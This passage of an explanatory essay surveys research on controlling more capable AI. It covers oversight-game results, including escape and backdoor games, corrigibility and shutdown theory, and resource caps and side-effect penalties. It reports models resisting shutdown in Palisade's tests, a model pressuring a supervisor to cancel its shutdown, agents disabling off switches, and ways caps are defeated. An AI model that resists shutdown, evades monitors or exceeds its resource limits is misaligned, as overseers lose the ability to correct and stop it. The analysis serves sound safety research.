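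They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is intelligent enough to play, then rise, then level off when extra intelligence no longer helps. They tested this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who goes first can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21, so a child who knows this trick and goes first will beat a superintelligence. The models' results roughly followed the expected pattern, and the best ones levelled off once they had discovered the trick.

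The four oversight games are harder, and their results are the best quantitative evidence for Rudnick's side. The last column gives the estimated chance that nested oversight succeeds against a system whose general intelligence is 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Effect of greater general intelligence | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers have to identify a secret killer among the players | Helps both sides, the Guards more | 13.5% |
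| Debate | A judge has to pick the correct side in a debate between two models | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer has to spot a hidden fault in a program | Helps both sides, the Houdini more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor has to stop an AI from escaping in a story that a third model narrates | Helps the monitor, with little effect on the AI | 9.4% |

Oversight succeeds most often in Debate, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time in that game. In the other three games, oversight succeeds in fewer than one in seven cases. Engels and colleagues find that success generally becomes less likely as the capability gap grows.

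Adding intermediate overseers helps only if the design of the game favours the Guard. Suppose that neither side has an advantage when the players are equally intelligent, and that each extra point of general intelligence adds one point of skill. A Guard that faces a Houdini 400 points stronger then wins about 9 per cent of the time. An intermediate overseer splits this into two gaps of 200 points. Each step succeeds about 24 per cent of the time, but both have to succeed, so the overall chance is less than 6 per cent. Now suppose the game gives the Guard an advantage worth 1,000 points. Against a Houdini 1,000 points stronger, a single overseer wins half the time, while a chain of five steps of 200 points each succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. The calculation depends on the strong assumption that an AI becomes a trustworthy overseer once oversight of it has succeeded.

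The percentages in the table are extrapolations, since no two models in the study were 400 points apart. Their ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377. The experiments took place in early 2025 with models that are now far behind the best. Engels and colleagues point out that they only told the models to be deceptive, that the hidden faults were simpler than real ones, and that acting out an escape in a story is very different from escaping.

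The gap in intelligence also does not explain all of the low success rates. In Wargames, stronger models were hardly better at escaping than weaker ones, so the success rate of 9.4 per cent is low mainly because the game makes escape easy. Backdoor Code is more worrying, because intelligence helps the attacker more than the reviewer. But the stronger models did better because they were more likely to produce a fault that worked, not because they hid their faults better.

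All four games concern narrow outcomes, such as whether an AI escapes, so the results bear on sufficient control. But the games mostly test whether one side can outwit the other. The reviewer in Backdoor Code can only read the program and judge it. In practice, a company could also run the program without network access or reject any code without a proof. The results are therefore strong evidence against oversight that depends on detecting a more intelligent opponent's deception, but weaker evidence against physical barriers or formal checks.

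### Differences in speed and complexity

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, reaches nearly the same conclusion as Rudnick, though he does not claim that control is logically impossible. In *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025), he argues that superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who built it. He defines "meaningful human control" as requiring that people can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

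Emergency shutdown is a form of sufficient control because it concerns one outcome, and so are narrow boundaries on behaviour. The power to override decisions is sufficient control if it applies only to a short list of them, but is close to full control if people must be able to review and reverse every one. The power to give the system any goal at any time is also close to full control, because its goals affect everything it does. A complete understanding of a superintelligence, though not itself control, would be about as demanding as full prediction.

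Aguirre requires all five, so by his definition people would lack meaningful control over a system they could not understand, even if they could shut it down at any time. His case rests instead on the argument that control is a contest against a faster opponent that is better at strategy, and that people will lose it whatever constraints they start with. This directly challenges sufficient control, but it has the same weakness as the chess analogy, because some constraints leave the stronger side no winning move. However, an AI may have many ways to act on the world, and people would have to find and block every one that matters, which supports his argument.

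Aguirre illustrates the difference in speed with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of everyone else in a rapidly growing company. A year for the company feels like about a week to him, and an hour-long meeting for him lasts more than two days for his staff. In the retelling by Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, the company ends up working around him. He cannot approve every decision, so the analogy is a good argument against full control.

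He could still enforce a few fixed rules. If the company's bank refuses any payment above a certain sum without his signature, his slowness delays large payments but doesn't let them through. He is much worse at changing the rules. If his staff discover that they can split a large payment into many small ones, they can do so for months before he finishes reading the first report. Speed therefore does much more harm to limits that people have to keep repairing than to limits that are right from the beginning.

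The company's complexity causes a similar problem. The chief can refuse a payment without understanding the business, but he may need to understand much of it to know which payments to refuse.

Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, has similar fears. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as seeing a reasonable chance that within a year there will be AI systems much better than humans at almost everything. Christiano thinks people would have "very little chance of competing with them or controlling them". But in Christiano and Wiblin, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he wants them to slow down until their security and risk management are good enough.

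Aguirre also allows that sufficient control might be possible in theory, if engineers built a superintelligence from formally verified systems, with extreme care and gradual increases in capability. He adds that this would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities, because companies are racing one another and face economic pressure to delegate more and more to AI. A company may give its AI internet access or remove a spending limit because a competitor has already done so, and the AI then does not have to outwit anyone to get past the limit.

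## Shutdown as a limited goal

Shutdown is the standard example of a narrow outcome that people might secure against a more capable AI. An operator who can turn a system off does not have to choose its plans, follow its reasoning or match its abilities. A company that has lifted every other limit to keep up with its competitors could still stop its AI if the switch worked. But this outcome may be hard to secure, because a capable AI might disable the switch, move to another computer or persuade the operator not to use the switch. Whether it would do any of these things depends partly on its goals.

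### Stopping from outside and stopping on request

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, compares two agents. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, almost certainly doesn't know that people can shut it down and has no means of preventing them. Whether it stops depends only on the people at the switch. An imaginary agent called Robot knows about its off switch, has a goal and can disable the switch, so whether Robot stops also depends on what Robot wants. ("Wants" is shorthand here. The argument only requires that the agent act as if it had goals.)

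An operator can stop an AI from outside, for example by cutting its power, or rely on its disposition to stop when told to. In Bostrom's terms, cutting the power is capability control, and the disposition is a result of motivation selection. Cutting the power stops any AI that runs on one machine in a locked room, whatever its goals. The operator can check the cables, locks and network connections this method depends on without understanding the AI. A disposition to stop is more useful when the operator can't reach every machine the AI runs on, but it is much harder to check.

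How well a shutdown switch works also depends on whether the AI resists. Suppose the switch fails once in a thousand attempts when the AI does not resist, but the AI has a 5 per cent chance of resisting and would then defeat the switch half the time. The overall chance of failure is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 2.6 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from possible resistance. Better maintenance would hardly help, so to reduce the risk much, the operator has to make the switch harder to defeat or the AI less likely to resist.

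### What "off" has to cover

Suppose an AI that manages a firm's deliveries receives a stop order. By then it may have started a copy of itself on rented computers, written a new program to negotiate with suppliers and asked a contractor to collect goods next week. Cutting the power to the original machine would not stop any of these. If the firm wants them to stop too, it has to know that they exist and include them in the target outcome.

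A broader definition of "off" also calls for more judgement. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, point out that an AI that runs on a single computer and has hardly acted in the world could save its state to disk and turn off the power. But an AI that is halfway through constructing a building may endanger people nearby if it immediately lets go of its heavy machinery. If it takes down what it has built, parts of the AI must stay active for hours or days. If it first has to dispose of dangerous materials, it may do so in a way nobody intended. "The processor has no power ten seconds after the order" is easy to check, but as a definition it is adequate only for the AI on the single computer.

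Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. Under an amendment that the National Law Review reported in July 2026, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that the Act does not address the risk of an AI escaping human control, and they consider the practical effectiveness of such stopping mechanisms debatable.

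### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues introduced corrigibility as a research problem because they expected most advanced agents to resist shutdown by default. They consider an AI that maximises a utility function, which is a numerical score for outcomes. Whatever the score measures, the AI can usually score higher by continuing to run. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off.

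Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this reasoning needs further premises. An AI may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and staying switched on may help with one goal but conflict with the others. He also restricts the problem to cases where the AI's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. Such a catastrophe would set back many goals, so an AI with those goals would have a reason to stop. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks resistance is inevitable. But operators will usually want to stop a system well before a catastrophe, when neither they nor the AI can be sure where its actions are leading.

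A similar dispute concerns a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Roughly, they proved that for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, the best policy avoids shutdown because shutdown closes off options. If an agent can reach six final states and only one is "off", a random assignment of rewards makes "off" the best in one case out of six. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how a particular agent will behave. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, so the one-in-six figure doesn't predict how likely a trained AI is to favor shutdown. It also gives no reason to assume that training will produce one of the exceptional sets of goals that do favor it.

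To be corrigible, in the sense of Soares and colleagues, an AI must at least tolerate people's attempts to correct it or turn it off, and preferably assist them. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself and builds new systems. For the special case of a shutdown button, they look for a utility function with five properties:

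1. The AI shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues argue that an AI penalised for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button would still have a reason to look for forms of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. They want an AI that never has an incentive to resist shutdown, and they think it unwise to build one that has the incentive but can't act on it. That is good advice for designers, but operators who are unsure whether the designers have followed it still need a switch that works even if the AI resists.

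### Utility indifference

One way to remove the incentive is to make shutdown exactly as valuable to the AI as continuing. Suppose its normal work is worth 100 points to it, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its operators will press the button. By giving up 5 points' worth of work, it can change that chance to 10 or 90 per cent. If the operators press the button, the AI receives a fixed number of points for shutting down and the lost work makes no difference. Its expected scores are:

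| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

If the AI gets 0 points for shutting down, it does best by keeping the shutdown button from being pressed, and if it gets 200, it does best by getting the button pressed. It leaves the button alone only when the points for shutting down are close to what it expects to get by continuing to run. The two values will not stay close by themselves. For example, an AI that wins a lottery has more to lose from shutdown.

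Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong proposed, adjusts the balance automatically. If *U*ₙ is the normal utility function and *U*ₛ is one that rewards shutting down, an AI that has taken action *a* receives *U*ₛ plus a correction when someone presses the button:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*]

Here E stands for expected value. The correction replaces the score the AI expected from shutdown with the score it expected from carrying on, so its total expected score is the same in both cases. Soares and colleagues prove that such an AI shuts down after a press and does not give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely.

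But this AI also has no reason to preserve its ability to shut down. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery and would need an extra minute to make the machines obey stop commands. It won't take that minute, no matter how dangerous the machines would be after the shutdown button is pressed, because the correction compensates it for any loss of shutdown utility. It therefore fails the fourth condition, which covers successors and delegated tasks.

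The AI also has an incentive to make sure the button is pressed whenever it gets bad news. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss gives the AI 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. The AI can also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin shows tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. Because the correction gives the AI the same 10 points when the button is pressed, the AI builds the arm. If it couldn't reach the button, it might instead plan to do damage after every bad result, so that people would press the button for it.

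Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with the machinery but still makes the AI behave as if it had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles. The LessWrong page *utility indifference* advises readers to be suspicious of any formula that subtracts a utility function, as the correction does. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, adds a safety layer whose key parts the AI has an incentive to protect. He proves that the layer works in a large class of simulated worlds without hostile forces, and warns that hostile forces in other worlds could be strong enough to break it.

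### The off-switch game

An AI might also accept shutdown because it expects people to have good reasons for it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that aims to serve a human but is unsure what she values. The robot can bypass the off switch and act at once, turn itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to decide whether to switch it off.

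Suppose that the action is worth +10 to her with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4, and that turning the robot off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If she always judges correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. If she errs with probability *e* in either case, waiting is worth

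0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

The robot does better by waiting only if waiting is worth more than 2, so the error rate *e* must be below 0.4. Waiting is worth 5 at an error rate of 10 per cent, but only 1 at 50 per cent.

The threshold depends on the robot's confidence. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is better when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, so the robot defers only if the human errs less often than the robot expects to err by acting. A robot that is 99 per cent sure defers only to someone who errs in fewer than one in a hundred decisions. This is a serious limitation for superintelligence, since such a system might be confident about most things and would know how often people make mistakes.

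A robot is sometimes right not to defer, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. They also model adults who make more mistakes when less is at stake. In their formula, a person who wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 12 per cent of the time would wrongly stop one worth 1 about 45 per cent of the time.

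Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues extend the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), and find that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon model humans of limited rationality and show that, in this version, an AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human values.

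The AI also has to be uncertain about which goal is right, not only about how to achieve it. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but isn't sure how. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It would treat their objection as evidence about the drugs, when they are disputing the goal. The game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot's goal is to serve the human, which is a strong assumption about its motivation.

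### Learning from interruptions

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, trying actions and repeating those that earn rewards. If operators interrupt such a system often enough, it may learn to avoid being interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. The average reward for going out falls to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

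Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as though nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning, a common method, has this property but that Sarsa, a similar one, does not unless designers modify it. Both methods estimate the value of an action partly from what comes next. Q-learning uses the best action available at the next step, while Sarsa uses the one the agent actually takes. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, but an interruption forces the agent into one worth 2. If the present step earns nothing and the next step's value is discounted by 10 per cent, Q-learning records a value of 9 and Sarsa records 1.8. An agent using Sarsa therefore learns to avoid places where people interrupt it.

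The proof about Q-learning assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so its world contains no irreversible acts. The agent must also keep exploring, which constant interruptions would prevent, so the button must sometimes fail. On one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove adequate, the button may fail as often as one time in ten in a state the agent has visited 100 times, and one time in a hundred after 10,000 visits. That may be acceptable when training a warehouse robot, but not when an operator needs reliable shutdown from the first day.

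They also assume that the designers have given the agent the right reward function. Their result shows that learning need not create a habit of avoiding interruption, but an agent that understands its situation could still work out a reason to resist.

### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

Thornley's three theorems apply to a wider class of agents than those that maximise a utility function. In the basic setting, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. One theorem shows that an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what will happen without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers what will happen after one. The theorem assumes six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and doesn't mind manipulating the button in itself.

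Another theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts and which prefers more facts to fewer. It can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, which makes 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If its preferences are complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two options or finds them exactly as good, it can lack a preference in at most 6 pairs. For example, if 3 facts in a short run are exactly as good as 2 in a long one, then 4 facts in a short run must be better than 2 in a long one. The agent therefore has a reason to influence the button in at least 30 pairs.

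In his last theorem, Thornley proves that an agent with even a little patience will in some cases accept a loss now to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses. An agent with no patience isn't much use, because it will never give up anything now for a larger gain later.

Thorstad replies with a story about his dog, which picks up something unpleasant on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat the thing, but once asked, it prefers to let go. An AI could similarly prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks. The distinction is useful, but it explains only why an agent would obey a request it has received, and such an agent could still escape before anyone asks it to stop.

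Training an AI to dislike manipulating its shutdown button would also avoid the theorem about prevention. Thornley doubts this can give any real assurance, because "manipulating the button" is a complicated idea and nobody can yet look inside an AI and confirm that its dislike is general and strong enough to hold in all likely circumstances.

He proposes instead to give up completeness. A person may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none if the law firm offers an extra £100. Thornley wants AI systems to treat long and short runs in this way, while still preferring more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose the fact-finding agent will discover 5 facts in a long run or 3 in a short one if it leaves its button alone. Trying to prevent a press makes a long run more likely, but the effort leaves the agent with one fewer fact in either case,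 4 or 2. An ordinary agent might accept that loss for a better chance of a long run. An agent that compares only runs of the same length does better at either length by leaving the button alone.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on small grids, where a button could delay the game's end. Agents received less reward if they repeatedly chose the same game length. They learned to collect coins effectively and to choose between long and short games more or less at random, as one would expect if they preferred neither.

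These agents did not understand shutdown, so it is uncertain whether the same training would work on a system that does. Thorstad also argues that solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance. One example might be an AI that won't use any resources to stop someone from pressing its shutdown button, and so won't protect the button from a thief.

### AI that seeks shutdown

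In *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose an AI whose final goal is to be shut down. Its operators keep the shutdown button out of its reach and press it when the AI has finished a useful task. If the AI becomes capable enough to escape their control, it will shut itself down instead of harming anyone. The goal therefore works as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities.

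Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection, which is that an AI that wants people to press its shutdown button may do something harmful to make them press it. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious. How serious it is depends on whether doing the task is the easiest way for the AI to get shut down. If a day's work would get it shut down in the evening but a threat would do so in five minutes, the AI has a reason to make the threat. The operators could refuse to give in, but that would leave a dangerous system on. It's also unclear whether an AI that only wants its own process to end would care if its copies kept running.

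### Nayebi's proofs

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) first proves that no single reward function can meet all five conditions for a shutdown button across a class of environments where the AI can tamper with its reward and some disasters earn it points. He therefore gives the AI five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The AI maximises their weighted sum, with weights that ensure success at the task can never outweigh the safety scores.

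For a game with one round, Nayebi proves that if the AI's scores are weighted suitably, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, with 7 for deference, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. The AI scores +1 for deference if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts alone, so acting alone lowers its total by 14 points. Even if acting alone raised its scores for truthfulness, side effects and its task from the lowest possible to the highest, it would gain only 13 points (8 + 3 + 2), so the AI waits.

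This design secures shutdown, but it requires the AI to ask for approval before every action, so people have a veto over everything it does and someone has to review each request. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible AI is not necessarily beneficial. To show that his design benefits people, he assumes that the human turns the AI off whenever its proposed action would be worse than shutdown, which is a strong assumption when the AI is much more capable than its supervisor.

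A further theorem covers several rounds and an AI that has learned the five scores imperfectly, and bounds the chance that the AI ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. It requires weights that make each of three safety margins greater than 2*γ*/(1 − *γ*) times a total that includes all the weights, where the discount factor *γ* is the value of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now. The margin for irreversible effects is smaller than the fourth weight, and so smaller than a quarter of the total, which means the condition can hold only if *γ* is below one ninth. An AI that values the next round so little could hardly carry out a long project, which fits Thornley's conclusion that patience and shutdown conflict.

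The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. When *γ* is 0.1, it multiplies the learning errors by about 11,000 for five rounds and by more than a billion for ten. The true risk may be far lower, but the theorem guarantees little beyond the first few rounds.

Nayebi then considers an AI that an attacker has altered. No program can decide in every case whether such an AI will ever violate corrigibility, for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. But he proves that a program that makes random choices can efficiently check whether the AI will do so within a fixed number of steps. The developer can then prove the result to an outsider without revealing the AI's code or its users' data.

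This shows how much a fixed period can help. But the certificate expires when the period ends, and an AI that behaves well for a thousand steps may misbehave on the next. Random checks can also miss rare failures. If an AI fails once in 10,000 runs, a thousand test runs have about a 90 per cent chance of showing no failures.

### What shutdown tests have found

Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, began reporting shutdown experiments in 2025. As Thorstad recounts, Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues there gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. In results they published in 2026, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent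 of the time.

How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when they told it more clearly that shutdown came before the current task. When they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, the rate fell to 2 per cent.

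Schlatter and colleagues conclude that resistance can arise in some leading systems and be hard to remove. Others think the models were mostly following unclear instructions. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model. Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that only Grok 4 kept resisting at a high rate after a plain instruction to comply.

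The dispute matters most for predicting what later systems will do. A model that continues because its orders conflict gives little evidence of a drive to survive, and clearer orders may solve the problem. But for the operator, the system has failed to stop whatever the cause, and even a 2 per cent failure rate is high for an emergency stop.

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a safety report published with the model in 2025, describes a fictional scenario in which the model tried to pressure a supervisor into cancelling a planned shutdown. The model was not simply finishing a task. However, researchers had designed the scenario, so the result shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. More capable systems have since replaced all these models, so neither the high rates nor the reassuring ones necessarily apply to their successors.

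In Palisade's tests, the researchers could always have switched off the computer. That is enough as long as an AI runs only on machines its operators control, which depends on limits to its access. If an AI can copy itself, delegate work or influence the person at the switch, shutdown is still a limited goal, but achieving it may depend on the AI's motivation. The operators need an AI that won't interfere with being stopped, even if its values are imperfect. This must hold whenever someone might want to stop the AI, including in situations nobody has tested, and for every system it builds. No current proof or experiment shows that a general AI able to get past its off switch would meet this requirement.

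## Limiting access to resources and preventing irreversible acts

Besides being able to shut an AI down, operators may want to limit its money, computing power, network connections or equipment, or to prevent it from doing anything irreversible. They can often enforce limits on resources just by counting them. Preventing irreversible acts is harder, because someone has to recognise them in advance and intervene early enough.

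### What a cap limits

The payment gate's method also works for other resources if the AI has to obtain them at a point where someone can count them or shut them off. Some caps don't need a program. For example, if a computer's only power source is a 3-kilowatt generator and each processor uses 700 watts, the computer can run at most four processors, whatever it is calculating.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha explains that patients may operate an infusion pump themselves after major surgery, pressing a button for more of a painkiller that could kill them. Nobody can verify in advance what a patient in pain will do, yet the pump has to be safe regardless. A maximum dose per hour makes it safe.

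Greater intelligence doesn't help an AI exceed a sound resource cap, but it helps the AI achieve more within it. An AI that learns to do its calculations with half the computing power has in effect doubled its computing allowance. Under a fixed cap, an improving AI can therefore achieve more while consuming the same amount. To keep its results constant too, operators would have to lower the cap as the AI improved, and they would need a good idea of its capabilities to know by how much.

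### What defeats a cap

A cap on resources covers only the channels its designers thought of. A check that counts payments from one account misses goods that a supplier delivers on credit, and a limit on a company's own computers misses those the AI rents elsewhere. The AI agents' takeover of OpenAI's test cluster shows that a leading developer can leave gaps in a boundary it means to enforce, but it doesn't show that no boundary can hold, since the fault lay in the set-up.

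People can also give the AI resources beyond the cap. An employee may pay a bill for it, or a customer may lend it his computer, because the AI has persuaded them or because they profit from its work. An AI that gives good investment advice could probably find many people willing to hold money for it. The company can require two signatures for every exception to the cap, but that rule doesn't bind outsiders.

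Permitted steps may add up to a forbidden result. A running total catches a large payment that the AI has split into small ones, but an AI that may spend £1,000 a day on things that last can own £365,000 worth of them after a year. The operators therefore need to limit what it holds as well as what it spends. Combinations are harder to limit. A ladder, a pair of bolt cutters and a hired van are each harmless, but together they could be used for a burglary. If a shop sells 1,000 products, there are more than 166 million possible sets of three, and nobody can check them all. With an approved list of 50 products there are only 19,600, which a patient team could check. A short list of approved products is therefore much easier to police than a long list of forbidden ones, though the AI can't use anything that hasn't been approved.

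### Irreversibility and reachability

State *y* is reachable from state *x* if some course of action leads from *x* to *y*. An act that takes the world from *x* to *y* is irreversible if *x* is not reachable from *y*.

Taken literally, this definition makes every act irreversible. Someone who closes a door and opens it again has not restored the earlier state, because time has passed and the hinges have worn a little. A useful description of states must leave out such differences, and whoever writes it decides which differences count.

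Reachability can also be a matter of degree. A company can rebuild a warehouse that has burnt down, but this may take a year. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define *R*(*x*, *z*) as a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well an agent in state *x* can reach state *z*. In the simplest version, *R* is the probability that the agent ever reaches *z* by the best route. In another, *R* is lower the more steps the route takes.

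They use this to penalise an agent for side effects that nobody listed in advance. Let *x* be the state after the agent's latest action, and let the baseline *b* be the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing instead. The penalty, which they call relative reachability, is

*d* = the average over all states *z* of max(*R*(*b*, *z*) − *R*(*x*, *z*), 0)

The measure *d* is the average loss of reachability that the action caused. The agent's reward falls by *β* times *d*, where *β* is a number the designers choose.

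Suppose a robot crosses a room with two vases. Each vase is either whole or broken, so there are four states if we ignore the robot's position. The robot can reach all four while both vases are whole. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only the two states in which that vase is broken, so it loses half the states and the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both at once loses three of the four, for a penalty of 0.75. An older measure, which checks only whether the baseline is still reachable, gives a penalty of 1 in either case, so a robot that was going to break one vase anyway would have no reason to spare the other.

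If *β* is 10, the penalty for breaking one vase is 5 points, and the robot will walk around the vase if it would lose fewer than 5 points by doing so. A robot that has to break two eggs to make an omelette worth 50 points will still make it, because the penalty is only 7.5 points. The designers therefore don't need to tell the robot which objects it may break.

The method depends heavily on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues show that an agent may interfere with other people if the baseline is its starting state. In one of their simulations, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have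 broken without the agent's help.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems but creates another. When an AI is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment would lead to a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the AI gets no penalty for spilling it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but say one is difficult to define for tasks in general.

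### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. They give an agent a main goal and several auxiliary goals, and penalise it for any action that changes how well it could pursue the auxiliary ones. They call this attainable utility preservation. If *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is the best score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* after action *a*, the agent's reward for *a* is

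*R*(*a*) − *λ* × (sum of |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|) / (sum of *Q*ᵢ(nothing))

where *R* is the reward for the main goal and *λ* sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose a factory robot has three auxiliary goals: making parts on a machine, keeping the floor clean and stacking crates. If it does nothing, it can expect to score 10, 6 and 4 on them, or 20 in total. A shortcut earns it a main reward of 1 but wrecks the machine, which lowers the first score to 0. With *λ* at 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 10/20, or 0.335, which leaves 0.665. A slower route earns 0.9 and scuffs the floor, which lowers the second score from 6 to 5. The penalty is then 0.67 × 1/20, or about 0.03, which leaves about 0.87. The robot takes the slower route, and would do so even if its main reward didn't take machines into account.

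The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want. In a small simulated world where the agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner, five randomly generated goals were enough to stop it from doing so. Damaging things makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have specified. The penalty counts gains in the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals as well as losses. An agent that hides from people who want to correct it can pursue most goals better than one they have switched off, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage hiding. For that reason, versions of both methods that penalised only losses disabled an off switch in tests.

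Delayed effects cause a known failure even when the penalty includes gains. Suppose an agent will be switched off permanently after two steps unless it disables its off-switch first. One auxiliary goal gives it a point for every step it stays on, with each point worth 0.4 per cent less than the one before, so disabling the switch now and staying on forever is worth 250. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step and expect 249. The penalty is based only on the difference of 1 and leaves out the other 249, so it is too small to stop the agent from disabling the switch.

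Turner and colleagues corrected this by having the agent simulate doing nothing for several steps after each possible action. This version got the best outcome in all five of their test worlds, while an ordinary learning agent failed in three. But it had a perfect model of each world and looked only nine steps ahead. Nobody can give an AI a perfect model of the real world, and some of the irreversible effects people worry about most would take years to appear. An agent might also get around the penalty by building a second agent without one.

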